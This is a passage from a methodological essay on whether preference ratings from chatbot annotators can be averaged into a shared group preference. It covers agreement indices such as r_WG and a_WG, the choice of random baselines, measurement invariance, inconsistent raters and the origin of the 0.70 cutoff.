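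People can also converge without exchanging reasons. *Generating agreement in computer-mediated groups* (2001) reports an experiment in which groups of five answered multiple-choice problems over three rounds. Members were anonymous and could exchange only a few characters showing their positions, yet they reached agreement. In *DeliChess* (2026), trainees labelled utterances from conversations about chess puzzles, then revised their labels after seeing a reference set. Their average agreement with the reference rose from 65.4% to 92.3%. The paper warns against reading the second figure as independent agreement between annotators, because it measures how the trainees responded to the reference.

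Group discussion may also change what the labels mean. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) asked annotators to identify language that demeans autistic people. When the annotators worked alone, half of them chose a middle category, "ableist but not anti-autistic", for certain sentences. When they labelled as a group, they called all of these sentences explicitly anti-autistic. The discussion may have persuaded those who had chosen the middle category, or they may have gone along with the others.

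One way to tell whether raters were persuaded or just went along with the group is to ask for their private ratings again afterwards. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) used this design with AI models as raters. Groups of three models rated something privately, agreed on a joint rating, and then rated it privately again. When they judged scientific papers, their joint ratings were modestly closer to human reviewers' verdicts than the average of their first private ratings. Their final private ratings were also more accurate than their first ones, so the models had not merely given way in the group. The study could measure this improvement because it had the reviewers' verdicts for comparison. When people rate how blunt they like a chatbot to be, there is no such verdict, so a second private rating can show whether they changed their minds but not whether they became more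 accurate.

Deliberative polls similarly record public opinion before and after discussion. *DeliberationBench* (2026) draws on four large American polls, including a 2023 forum held by Meta in which 393 people considered how human-like chatbots should be and how much they should adapt to each user. The participants interacted, so the claim that annotators never meet doesn't apply to them. But any agreement that emerged was only among the participants. It may indicate what other Americans, most of whom have not had similar discussions, would think if they did.

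Deliberation can also be useful when it doesn't end in agreement. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) emphasizes that deliberation brings out the arguments and evidence behind disagreements, which shows policymakers where people disagree. If 36 people talk for a weekend and still split 22 to 14, the developer learns that they remain divided even after hearing each other's reasons, which 36 separate ratings could not show.

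### Nations and religions as groups

Some groups of annotators probably do have a common environment, even if their members have never met. Two Brazilians may have gone to similar schools, lived under the same laws and watched the same television. Two Catholics may have heard the same texts read in different churches. These shared experiences are on a larger scale and last longer than any that a team provides.

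Nijstad and colleagues' rule about pre-existing differences applies differently to annotation panels. An engineer's introversion existed before the team did, so the team cannot have caused it. A Brazilian annotator's dislike of blunt criticism also existed before the panel, but Brazil had been influencing that person since childhood, and the developer wants to describe the country, not the panel. The argument therefore shows that agreement within a panel is insufficient evidence of a national preference, not that such a preference is impossible.

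The developer would need to propose what produced the agreement and look for evidence of it. If the explanation is that Brazilian schools teach pupils to soften criticism, people who attended those schools should agree with each other more than with people who moved to Brazil as adults. Comparisons with other countries can also help show whether the cause is specific to Brazil. Weller and Baer's *Measuring Within- and Between-Group Agreement* (2002) describes methods for measuring agreement within and between samples to separate beliefs that several groups share from beliefs unique to one. If 90% of Brazilians choose answer A, and so do 90% of Kenyans and 90% of Swedes, the Brazilians' agreement is unlikely to come from anything specific to Brazil.

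Smaller communities can also have common exposures. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared how toxic online content seemed to members of the group it targeted and to outsiders. Outsiders rated content targeting Asian people as less toxic than Asian annotators did, but they rated content targeting Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did. People who have faced similar insults may judge them similarly even if they have never met, so a demographic label can be informative. But a difference between groups doesn't establish that the members of either group agree with each other.

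Low agreement among raters from one nation may not rule out treating them as a group, since the psychologist Shalom Schwartz holds that a national culture can exist without consensus among its members.

### The dispute over averaging in climate research

Climate researchers disagree about how much to assume about groups. In 2019 the *Journal of Organizational Behavior* published two opposing papers on the question. One of them, Kessler's critique of sharedness, lists two assumptions that cause problems if they are wrong, besides those about random error and a uniform social situation: that the group has clear boundaries and that its average means something. Where these assumptions fail, Kessler thinks individual perceptions may be more informative than the group score.

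In *Climate as a group level phenomenon*, Luria (2019) replied that climate belongs to groups because groups influence which events people are exposed to, how they interpret those events, and how their perceptions persist. Luria also argued that combining several people's ratings measures a climate more accurately, and compared this to the "wisdom of the crowds".

The theoretical half of Luria's defence is plausible for a hospital ward, where nurses see the same incidents and discuss them. It offers little support for averaging the ratings of 36 strangers, who share no such experiences and don't talk to each other. It would apply better to a nation with a strong common norm, though the developer would first have to show that the norm exists.

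Like Glick's argument, the point about accuracy applies to judgments about what an answer contains but not to reports of personal taste. The two halves of Luria's case are also in some tension, because averaging removes errors best when people make them independently, and colleagues who interpret events together may make the same errors.

Kessler and Luria come closest to agreeing about group boundaries. Luria accepts that averaging loses information and suggests using measures of variability to make up for it. Luria also questions whether an organization's formal structure should define its groups. Informal groups of people who spend time together may be more natural units. Kozlowski and Klein cite Rentsch's finding that people from different units who met informally had developed a common view of their organization's culture.

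Like a formal unit, "people in Brazil" is a group that a developer can easily record but that may not reflect who influences whom. Brazilians who belong to the same church or use the same online forum might agree more with each other than with other Brazilians. Such divisions can exist even when overall agreement is high. Beus et al. (2012), in *Perceptual equivalence of psychological climates within groups*, studied a large multinational organization in which the usual agreement indices supported averaging in every case. When they divided employees by rank and by organizational heritage and tested whether the subgroups perceived the climate in equivalent ways, 8 of 12 analyses did not support averaging.

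## Asking raters a question they all understand alike

A developer who has chosen a group must also decide what to ask its members. Annotators give their own view when asked "Do you find this answer acceptable?" but describe other people when asked "Would people in your community find it acceptable?" In Chan's typology, this change is a shift of referent. A dataset might store the replies to both questions under the same label, "acceptability", even though the same person can sincerely answer yes to one and no to the other.

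### Personal and group wordings

Van Mierlo, Vermunt and Rutte (2009), in *Composing group-level constructs from individual-level survey data*, compared the two kinds of wording in a study of how teams' jobs are designed. Nijstad and colleagues report that, in this study, questions such as "Can you influence your work pace?" measured a different construct from questions such as "Can your team influence its work pace?". For example, a hospital ward that sets its own timetable controls its work pace, but a nurse who has to follow that timetable may not control their own.

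In *Can You Aggregate Individual-Level Data?*, the Human Capital Analytics Group at Copenhagen Business School explains how to check for such a difference. Researchers ask the same people both sets of questions and run a factor analysis, which clusters questions whose answers rise and fall together. If the personal questions form one cluster and the team questions another, they probably measure different things. Researchers can also correlate the two sets of answers among members of the same team. A low correlation means that members distinguish their own situation from the team's. A developer could run the same check by asking annotators both questions about a sample of chatbot answers.

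Questions about the group are popular partly because they tend to produce more agreement. Of the 194 reflective variables that Nijstad and colleagues examined, researchers measured 138 with questions about the team and 41 with questions about the individual. (The wording of the other 15 was unclear.) Nijstad and colleagues expect more agreement from team questions because all members are describing the same thing.

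Klein and colleagues found that asking about the group instead of the individual raised agreement on descriptive questions but lowered it on evaluative ones. For example, "our team meets every week" is a descriptive statement, and "our team's meetings are worthwhile" is an evaluative one. Whether a chatbot's answer is acceptable is an evaluative question, so a developer who switches to the community wording to increase agreement may reduce it instead.

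The better wording also depends on what the score has to predict. Wallace et al. pooled 58 samples from 50 studies of organizational climate. When employees rated how much their organization cared about its employees, team wordings had an average correlation of 0.39 with job performance, against 0.30 for personal wordings. Personal wordings had the higher average correlation with job attitudes such as satisfaction, at 0.64 against 0.43 for team wordings. Wallace et al. had predicted this pattern, arguing that people judge their own treatment more emotionally than other people's, and that job attitudes are partly emotional too.

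The evidence for an advantage is weaker for team wordings than for personal wordings. The 90% confidence intervals for job performance almost touch, and only three of the 41 samples behind that comparison used both wordings, so other differences between the studies may have contributed. The results do not support the abstract's claim that team wordings also predict customer service better. The correlations were 0.30 and 0.24 for one type of climate, with overlapping intervals, and 0.23 and 0.22 for the other.

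The analogy with annotation is loose, but it suggests that the personal question is better for a developer who wants to know whether users will be satisfied. The community question may suit a developer worried about a public complaint.

### Agreement about what other people think

Suppose six neighbours each rate a blunt chatbot answer. When asked for their own view, three give it a 4 and three give it a 5. They have never discussed the subject, and each assumes the others are easily offended. When asked how acceptable the neighbourhood would find it, all six say 2.

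The neighbours all gave the same answer to the community question, but they are mistaken about what their group likes. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. If the developer took their rating of 2 for a shared preference, the chatbot would learn to avoid answers that all six people like. Such agreement is evidence that the neighbours share a belief about the group. The developer can check whether that belief is correct by comparing it with the personal ratings of a representative sample.

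The word "acceptable" is also ambiguous. Social psychologists distinguish what people think most others do from what they think others approve of. An annotator could therefore answer the community question by guessing the neighbours' private opinions, or by reporting what people there can say without disapproval.

*What Kinds of Value Motives Guide People in Their Moral Attitudes?* (Vauclair, Fischer and colleagues, 2015) measured personal values and social expectations in the same 1,456 university students in Brazil, Finland, Germany, Japan, New Zealand, the Philippines, Turkey and the United Kingdom. The students rated a list of values twice, once on a scale from unimportant to important "to me" and once on a scale from something they were free to choose to something society expected. Vauclair and colleagues then calculated how much each set of ratings favoured openness to change, which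 includes following one's own interests, over conservation, which includes preserving the existing order for the good of the group. About half of the students rated one list and the rest rated another, so each half could serve as a check on the other.

Among individual students, the personal and expected scores were almost unrelated, with correlations of 0.13 in one half of the sample and −0.01 in the other. Among the country averages, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.67. In countries where students personally favoured openness more, students also tended to think society expected it more, but a student's view of what society expected barely predicted what that student valued.

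Some of this contrast may come from noise. Several of the scales were not very reliable, which weakens correlations between individuals more than correlations between averages. The country figures are also based on only eight countries, so one unusual country could change them a lot.

The average scores also differed in direction. On a scale where zero means that openness and conservation matter equally, the students' personal values averaged 0.40 and 0.60 in the two halves, on the side of openness. Their reports of what society expected averaged −0.75 and −0.98, on the side of conservation. The students may have been right about their societies, which also include their parents and grandparents. But a developer who treated these expectations as the students' own preferences would have wrongly concluded that the students leaned toward conservation.

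Vauclair and colleagues also asked how wrong the students considered divorce, abortion, euthanasia, suicide and prostitution. Students who personally favoured openness judged these less strictly. Once the analysis accounted for personal values, a student's own view of society's expectations added almost nothing to the prediction of their judgments. The country average of those views did help, so Vauclair and colleagues described social expectations as a group-level phenomenon. Averaged answers to the community question could likewise measure a country's norms reasonably well and still be a poor guide to what any one user wants.

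Even when people are asked about themselves, their answers can depend on the group they compare themselves with. Credé, Bashshur and Niehorster (2010), in *Reference Group Effects in the Measurement of Personality and Attitudes*, found that small changes to the instructions can lead people to rate themselves relative to a group they have in mind instead of in absolute terms. If people in a blunt country and a tactful one all rated their own taste for bluntness against that of their neighbours, most would call themselves average, and the difference between the countries would disappear from the data. A phrase such as "compared with most people" in the instructions could be enough to cause this.

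### Whether the answers are preferences at all

People can answer even a clearly worded question without having a view on it. In a 1964 study of public opinion, Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related. Many respondents seemed to have no stable opinion but answered anyway. Later researchers suggested that people do this to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

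Ghafouri and colleagues call such answers non-attitudes and distinguish them from genuine preferences, from measurement artifacts, which come from a failure of the task, and from constructed preferences, which people put together on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. For example, people choose differently when a doctor says a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when the doctor says it has a 10% mortality rate. Unlike non-attitudes, constructed preferences carry some information about a person's values.

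To tell these apart, Ghafouri and colleagues propose checking whether an annotator answers consistently when an item is repeated, when its wording changes but its meaning does not, when the order changes, and across different items about the same value. Most preference datasets do not allow this because annotators rarely see the same item twice. Ghafouri and colleagues used two that do, PRISM and PluriHarms. People score chatbots' replies in PRISM and the harmfulness of prompts in PluriHarms, both on scales of about 100 points.

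Ghafouri and colleagues first looked for pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, compared with 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms. The median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs, which suggests that the people who contributed the most pairs were more consistent than the rest. The PluriHarms figure probably overstates inconsistency, because it includes pairs of prompts that the researchers judged to differ in meaning.

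In PRISM, 44 of the inconsistent cases involved exactly the same prompt, reply and model, so a change in content could not explain why the scores differed by an average of 35 points. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases into their four categories.

| Kind of response | What lies behind it | Example from PRISM | Cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference and answers because the task requires it | One annotator scored a routine reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
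| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a judgment on the spot | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The task fails, or the annotator misreads it | A reply that only repeated the prompt got 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen the annotators |
| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real attitude, which may be unsettled | A reply agreeing that no one who leads an insurrection can be good got 63 and 85 | 1 | Train on it, and allow for differences between people |

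All 44 cases in the table were included because they were inconsistent, so the 57% figure for non-attitudes does not apply to PRISM ratings as a whole. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that every inconsistency about generic content, such as greetings, was a non-attitude. This follows partly from their definitions, because they used the content to separate non-attitudes from constructed preferences. The annotator who scored the greeting 10, 50 and 100 may also have been less erratic than it seems. If other replies were on the screen each time, the annotator could have been scoring the greeting against them.

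For PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues tested the effect of wording with seven pairs of prompts rated by 100 annotators. In three pairs, both prompts meant the same thing. An annotator's two scores for such a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. In the other four pairs, one prompt was more harmful, and annotators scored the less harmful one more than 15 points higher in 8% of cases.

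Ghafouri and colleagues argue that carelessness does not explain these results, because the inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks and vary with the wording and the type of content. The results make it hard to assume that every rating in a preference dataset records a settled preference, though seven pairs of prompts are too few to establish how common the problem is.

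### Removing inconsistent raters

A developer may want to drop people whose ratings carry no information. When Ghafouri and colleagues did this with PluriHarms, 18.6% of the majority's verdicts on harmfulness were reversed and the average harm rating rose. The people they removed had therefore given lower harm ratings, on average, than the people they kept.

The size of the rise is less clear. Ghafouri and colleagues write in their abstract that filtering moved mean ratings by over 13 points on the 100-point scale, and their introduction gives the figure as 13.2. But in their results, 13.19 points is the gap in mean ratings between the more consistent half of the annotators and the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only half that gap, about 6.6 points.

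Ghafouri and colleagues emphasize that more inconsistent annotators gave systematically lower harm ratings (a correlation of −0.65), so inconsistency is not random error around a common average. Averaging therefore can't be expected to cancel it out. The correlation doesn't show that the higher ratings are correct, and part of it could come from the scale itself. An annotator who gives every prompt 100 can't be inconsistent, while one who weighs each prompt separately might give two similar prompts 45 and 65. A filter that removes inconsistent annotators would then keep the first annotator, who thought less about the question, and drop the second.

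A test for inconsistency can also flag people whose views are real but unsettled. The annotator who scored the reply about insurrection 63 and 85 leaned the same way both times. Ghafouri and colleagues count this as a genuine preference, but the 22-point difference exceeds their threshold for inconsistency. They also accept that training on a weak preference can be defensible, for example when someone chooses answer A in 75% of contexts.

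Repeating questions is an unreliable way to separate such a person from someone with no preference. If each choice is independent, a person who picks A 75% of the time will change their answer to a repeated question 37.5% of the time (2 × 0.75 × 0.25). A person who picks at random will do so 50% of the time. Suppose a developer repeats four questions and removes everyone who changes at least two answers. The rule would remove 69% of the people who choose at random, but also 48% of those who pick their preferred answer 75% of the time.

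More repeated questions would separate the two groups better. A developer could also give inconsistent annotators less weight instead of removing them, and report the results with and without the adjustment. Readers need to know if the majority's verdict depends on the filter, as it did for almost a fifth of the PluriHarms prompts.

Removing inconsistent annotators might not distort a panel's demographic make-up much, because Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in inconsistency. Removing them can still change the balance of opinion, as the shift towards stricter ratings shows. It is unknown whether doing so produces a better reward model.

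### When one word has several meanings

Consistency checks can't detect that annotators understand a question differently if each one always applies their own understanding. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable.

Suppose a user has just lost a job, and the chatbot replies with an accurate but cold list of benefits and deadlines. An annotator who takes "helpful" to mean informative rates the reply 5, and one who takes the word to mean supportive rates it 2. They might agree that the reply is informative and unkind. Their ratings differ because they answered different questions, and each would probably give the same rating next week. If the chatbot gives the same information warmly, both annotators rate the reply 5. Their ratings now match even though they still interpret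 "helpful" differently, so the developer has no warning that they will rate the next cold but informative reply differently.

A measure has invariance if it works the same way in different groups. Without invariance, an average across the groups mixes answers to different questions. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the remedy depends on why annotators disagree. If they have different values, a developer might adapt the chatbot to each user, but if they read the question differently, the developer should fix the question.

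Beus et al. made the same distinction about workplaces. Two employees may both rate their organization as fair, one because managers explain decisions fully and the other because managers deliver them with kindness and respect. An agreement index compares only the numbers, so it would count the two as agreeing.

Beus et al. tested this in a multinational chemical company that had grown through mergers. They used answers from 8,452 people to 12 questions about safety, such as whether management stays strict about safety when work falls behind schedule. They divided the staff by rank and by whether people had joined through an acquired company, a merged company, direct hiring or a contractor. Values of r_WG, the agreement index, ranged from 0.93 to 0.97, far above the conventional minimum of 0.70.

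They then tested configural invariance, which requires the same questions to belong together in every subgroup. All 12 questions reflected a single factor, an overall view of safety, among people of each background. Next, they tested metric invariance, which requires each question to have the same factor loading in every subgroup. A loading describes how closely the answers to one question follow the overall view. For example, if tidy workspaces were central to managers' idea of safety but marginal to front-line workers' idea, the question about housekeeping would have a higher loading among managers.

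To test this, Beus et al. fitted one statistical model that let the loadings differ between subgroups and another that forced them to be equal. In the 8 of 12 comparisons that did not support averaging, forcing them to be equal made the model fit significantly worse. Of the four comparisons that passed, two compared managers with front-line staff, one among direct hires and one among contractors, and the other two compared people of different backgrounds at single sites.

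The 8 failures show that high agreement can't replace a test of meaning, but the subgroups' ideas of safety may have differed only slightly, because large samples make even small differences statistically significant. When Beus et al. compared the four backgrounds across the whole company, the comparative fit index, on which 1 is a perfect fit, fell only from 0.937 to 0.936. The drops were larger, between 0.011 and 0.014, at the three sites that failed. A developer running such a test should therefore look at the size of the difference as well as its significance.

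Comparing averages between groups requires scalar invariance as well as metric invariance. Under scalar invariance, people with the same underlying opinion give the same score on average, whichever group they belong to. If raters in one country avoid the ends of the scale, their averages could differ from another country's even though "helpful" means the same thing in both.

A developer who asks only "Which answer is more helpful?" can't run the test that Beus et al. used, because it needs several questions about the same concept. Asking separately whether an answer is informative, supportive and actionable would provide those questions and show which quality drives each group's overall ratings. Interviewing a few annotators from each group about what they took "helpful" to mean costs less, and could reveal different interpretations before the developer collects thousands of ratings.

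## Measuring agreement within a group

Once annotators understand a question the same way, a developer can measure how close their answers are. Organizational climate researchers usually do this with r_WG, which compares the spread of the ratings with the spread expected from random answers. In *Estimating Within-Group Interrater Reliability With and Without Response Bias*, James, Demaree and Wolf (1983) built the index on a formula from 1970, for cases where one set of judges rates a single thing, such as a manuscript or a manager. A developer has the same need when 36 annotators rate one chatbot answer.

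Correlations between raters are a poor measure of agreement. James and colleagues show this with made-up ratings from ten judges, who answer six similar questions about the same target and mostly choose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. The judges obviously agree, and their r_WG over the six questions is 0.97, but the average correlation between their answers is −0.11. A correlation measures whether two judges' ratings rise and fall together, and these ratings vary so little that the correlation mostly reflects noise.

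### Comparing the spread with random answers

For a single question, the formula is:

r_WG = 1 − S²/σ²

Here S² is the variance of the ratings, and σ² is the variance to expect from raters who answer at random. James and colleagues start by taking "at random" to mean that a rater is equally likely to pick any of the A options. If the options are numbered 1 to A, the average squared rating is then (A + 1)(2A + 1)/6, and the square of the average rating is (A + 1)²/4. Subtracting the second from the first gives the variance:

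σ² = (A² − 1)/12

The variance of random ratings is 2 on a five-point scale and 4 on a seven-point scale. If all raters give the same answer, S² is 0 and r_WG is 1. If their ratings are as spread out as random ones, r_WG is 0. An r_WG of 0.70 means the ratings have 30% of the random variance. On a five-point scale, that is a variance of 0.6, or a standard deviation of about 0.77. The formula assumes that the options are about equally spaced, so that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5.

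Researchers usually calculate S² by dividing the squared deviations by one less than the number of raters. For the scattered panel, whose ratings of blunt feedback were 1, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5, this gives 10/5, or 2. Its r_WG is therefore 0, the same as for people who answer at random. The split panel, with three 1s and three 5s, has a variance of 4.8 and an r_WG of −1.4.

Researchers disagree about what to do with negative values. James and colleagues attributed them to sampling error, and later recommended replacing them with 0. O'Neill (2017), in *An Overview of Interrater Agreement on Likert Scales for Researchers and Practitioners*, notes that this discards information, because a negative value can show that raters have gathered at opposite ends of the scale. Replacing negative values also makes average agreement look higher than it is. In simulations, Cohen, Doveh and Eick (2001), in *Statistical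 properties of the rWG(J) index of agreement*, found that this bias was negligible when the true agreement was high. A developer who suspects that annotators are divided should therefore keep the negative values. (Another remedy is to measure agreement within each camp and pool the results.)

### Choosing the random baseline

People with no real opinion may still choose the middle of the scale to be safe, or give high ratings to be kind. Their ratings then cluster, and r_WG with a uniform baseline counts the clustering as agreement. James and colleagues propose replacing σ² with the variance that such a bias alone would produce. The table shows their baselines for a five-point scale. The last column uses the same ratings in every row, with a variance of 0.28.

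| Baseline | Share choosing 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 | σ² | r_WG if S² = 0.28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 20% each | 2.00 | 0.86 |
| Triangular (pull to the middle) | 11%, 22%, 33%, 22%, 11% | 1.33 | 0.79 |
| Slight leniency | 5%, 15%, 20%, 35%, 25% | 1.34 | 0.79 |
| Moderate leniency | 0%, 10%, 15%, 40%, 35% | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Strong leniency | 0%, 0%, 10%, 40%, 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |

James and colleagues warn against choosing a baseline from the distribution of the ratings themselves. If most annotators rate an answer 4 or 5, they may be lenient, or the answer may be good. Other evidence is needed to tell which. One suggestion is to have judges fill in rating scales that have no questions attached. Similarly, a developer could ask annotators to rate nonsense replies, or to choose between two answers that differ only in length, to see which way they are biased.

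Meyer, Mumford and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Null Distributions When Calculating rwg*, list conditions that tend to bias raters, several of which are plausible in annotation work. Raters who are identified by name are more likely to give socially desirable ratings, raters under time pressure focus on a target's faults, and raters who face an ambiguous question tend to choose the middle of the scale. Meyer and colleagues also note that the researcher who chooses the baseline often wants to find agreement.

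Meyer and colleagues examined 440 calculations of r_WG from 111 studies, and 75.9% did not report a baseline. Of the 106 that did, about 70% used the uniform one. They then recalculated the values for studies in which they saw at least one reason to expect bias, assuming a uniform baseline wherever the study had not named one. With a slightly skewed baseline, 34% of the values that had been above 0.70 fell below it. With a heavily skewed baseline, 80% did. A conclusion about agreement can therefore depend heavily on which baseline is assumed. The recalculations don't show that those groups disagreed, because nobody measured how biased the raters were.

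Meyer and colleagues recommend reporting r_WG as a range, from its value under the most optimistic plausible baseline to its value under the most pessimistic. Using the table's values, a developer who could rule out only strong leniency would report 0.69 to 0.86.

Some researchers use a baseline of maximum disagreement, in which half of the raters choose each end of the scale. On a five-point scale, this baseline has a variance of 4, twice that of the uniform baseline, so it produces much higher r_WG values. Ratings with a variance of 1.2 have an r_WG of 0.40 against the uniform baseline and 0.70 against the maximum-disagreement baseline, where even random answers score 0.50. A published r_WG is therefore hard to interpret unless the authors name the baseline.

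### How extra questions raise the score

Developers often ask several questions about the same answer, such as whether it is clear, useful and complete. James and colleagues give a second formula for the average of J questions that measure the same thing:

r_WG(J) = J × r / (J × r + 1 − r)

Here r is the single-question r_WG, calculated from the average variance across the questions. Suppose r is 0.20, which means the raters are only a little closer together than random ones. With ten questions, the result is 2/(2 + 0.8), or 0.71, which passes the usual cutoff of 0.70 even though the raters agree no more on any question. With 20 questions, an r of about 0.10 is enough to pass, and with 50 questions about 0.04 is enough, so a long set of ratings passes almost automatically.

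The formula is equivalent to the Spearman-Brown formula, applied to questions instead of raters. James and colleagues reasoned that a judge's random errors partly cancel across questions, so judges' averages should be closer together than their single answers. Critics asked whether a formula for reliability belongs in an index of agreement. *Recent issues regarding r WG* (LeBreton, James and Lindell, 2005) replied by deriving the multi-question index without the Spearman-Brown formula. The new derivation gives the same values, so a score of 0.71 over ten questions still means that people barely agree on any one of them.

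James and colleagues saw it as an advantage that the formula makes the choice of baseline matter less. In their example, changing the baseline moved agreement between 0.36 and 0.86 for a single question, but only between 0.78 and 0.97 for six. However, compressing the scores into a narrower range also makes it harder to distinguish groups that agree from groups that don't.

Beus et al.'s study of the chemical company used 12 questions about safety and found r_WG values from 0.93 to 0.97. If those values come from the multi-question formula, average agreement on a single question was between about 0.53 and 0.73, which is respectable but much lower.

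Lindell, Brandt and Whitney (1999), in *A revised index of interrater agreement for multi-item ratings of a single target*, recommend a version without the adjustment. It compares the average variance directly with the baseline, so ten questions with an agreement of 0.20 still score 0.20. This version is better for a developer who wants to know how close the ratings are. The multi-question formula is also easy to misapply in annotation, because it requires questions that measure the same thing. Ratings of ten different chatbot answers don't meet this requirement, even if the annotators used the same scale for all of them.

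Adding questions does not always raise the multi-question index in practice, as Burke, Smith-Crowe and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Relative Importance and Interaction of Contextual and Methodological Predictors*, a meta-analysis of work climate studies. For example, five questions with an average agreement of 0.50 give an index of 0.83. If a researcher adds five questions that raters answer as if at random, the average agreement falls to 0.25 and the index falls to 0.77. The index is still above 0.70, even though half of the questions show no agreement.

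Burke and colleagues also found that the average r_WG across a study's groups varied with the number of questions, the reliability of the scale, the average group size, and how individualist or collectivist the national culture was. If the same holds for annotation, a difference in r_WG between two countries might reflect general habits of answering or relating to others more than agreement on the developer's question. A fairer comparison would use the same questions and panels of equal size, and check whether one country's annotators agree more on everything.

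### Average deviation and a_WG

The average deviation index is the average distance between each rating and the panel's mean. It doesn't square those distances, and it needs no baseline. The scattered panel's ratings are 2, 1, 0, 0, 1 and 2 points from its mean of 3, so its average deviation is 1. Lower values mean more agreement. The index is easy to explain because it is measured in points on the rating scale.

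The usual cutoff is A/6, or about 0.83 on a five-point scale, so the scattered panel fails. O'Neill points out that this cutoff assumes a uniform baseline and a minimum reliability of 0.70. A researcher who uses it therefore relies on assumptions that the index itself avoids. An earlier rule allowed an average deviation of up to 1 on both five-point and seven-point scales, and the scattered panel would just pass.

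Both r_WG and the average deviation can overstate agreement when a panel's mean rating is near the end of the scale. If an answer's average rating is 4.8 out of 5, few annotators can have given it a low rating, so the ratings must be close together. O'Neill cites a study by Brown and Hauenstein in which the mean rating and the multi-question r_WG correlated at 0.63. Good chatbots probably receive many high ratings, which alone could make their annotators seem to agree more.

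Brown and Hauenstein designed a_WG to correct for the mean. It compares the observed variance with the largest variance that is possible given that mean:

a_WG = 1 − 2S²/S²_max, where S²_max = (H − M)(M − L) × k/(k − 1)

H and L are the highest and lowest points on the scale, M is the mean rating, and k is the number of raters. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the variance is half the possible maximum, and −1 means the raters are as far apart as their mean allows.

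Suppose five of ten annotators rate an answer 3 and five rate it 4. Their r_WG is 0.86 and their a_WG is 0.87. If five rate another answer 4 and five rate it 5, r_WG is still 0.86, but a_WG falls to 0.71 because ratings can vary less when their mean is 4.5 than when it is 3.5. By Brown and Hauenstein's own guidelines, agreement has dropped from strong to moderate. On a five-point scale, a_WG needs at least four raters, and it has no clear interpretation for very extreme means. With ten raters, for example, it can't be used for a mean above 4.6.

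The three indices give these results for the panels of six:

| Panel | Ratings | r_WG (uniform baseline) | Average deviation | a_WG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Scattered | 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Split | 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 | −1.4 | 2 | −1 |

### Where the 0.70 cutoff came from

Researchers commonly treat an r_WG of 0.70 as enough agreement to average a group's ratings, and many cite James, Demaree and Wolf's 1984 article, the published version of their 1983 report. In *The Sources of Four Commonly Reported Cutoff Criteria*, Lance, Butts and Michels (2006) found that the article recommends no cutoff. They also searched 11 journals for articles from 2000 to 2004 that cited it. Of the 79 that cited it in connection with r_WG, 12 explicitly credited it with the 0.70 cutoff.

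Lance and colleagues traced the 0.70 rule to two other sources. One was a telephone call on 4 February 1987, in which James suggested the figure to a researcher named George, who cited the call in a 1990 article. The other was a 1988 book chapter in which James used 0.70 in examples without explicitly recommending it. Lance and colleagues found no articles that cited the chapter.

The 0.70 cutoff probably came from reliability research. George justified it by citing the psychometrician Jum Nunnally, who had given 0.70 as an acceptable reliability. A standard for reliability has no obvious bearing on agreement, but the mistake was natural, because James and colleagues had called r_WG a measure of reliability and accepted only in 1993 that it measures agreement. Nunnally had also been more demanding than George's citation suggests. He thought 0.70 was enough for the early stages of research,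 but wanted 0.80 for most basic research and at least 0.90 for important decisions about individuals.

An alternative is to sort values into bands. O'Neill reports that LeBreton and Senter call values up to 0.30 a lack of agreement, 0.31 to 0.50 weak, 0.51 to 0.70 moderate, 0.71 to 0.90 strong and anything higher very strong. They proposed these bands for every form of r_WG, which is hard to defend because random answers score 0.50 when the baseline is maximum disagreement, and scoring ten questions together can move a value from the lowest band to the strong one.

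LeBreton and Senter also thought the standard should be stricter when a decision has serious consequences for people, which seems right for annotation. A developer deciding which answers to discuss with annotators can use a rough standard, but one about to train a chatbot for a whole country on "shared" preferences should use a stricter one. O'Neill recommends choosing standards in advance, reporting several indices, and treating them as evidence for a judgment rather than as a pass-or-fail test.

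### Testing whether agreement exceeds chance

A significance test seems to offer a less arbitrary standard. It estimates how often random raters would agree at least as much as the real ones did. In *Accurate tests of statistical significance for r(WG) and average deviation interrater agreement* (2003), Dunlap, Burke and Smith-Crowe showed that the most common test, based on the chi-square distribution, was so conservative that it would often miss real agreement. They instead simulated large numbers of random panels and used the results to produce tables of critical values, which an observed r_WG or average deviation must beat to be significant.

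Small panels have difficulty meeting the simulated cutoffs for chance agreement. According to O'Neill, panels of three to five raters need a multi-question r_WG of at least about 0.75, or an average deviation below 0.40. The simulations assume that raters without an opinion choose every option equally often. In *Statistical Significance Criteria for the rWG and Average Deviation Interrater Agreement Indices*, Smith-Crowe, Burke and colleagues (2014) argued that the existing guidelines mostly applied under conditions that many researchers considered rare, and offered new guidelines.

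In large panels, by contrast, even slight agreement becomes statistically significant, a problem James had already raised about climate studies. A significant result is evidence that the raters did not all answer at random, but a developer needs much stronger evidence to say that they share a preference.

### Applying the indices to a choice between two answers

Organizational climate researchers designed these indices for rating scales, but reward models usually learn from choices between two answers. The results for such choices come from the formulas, not from a study.

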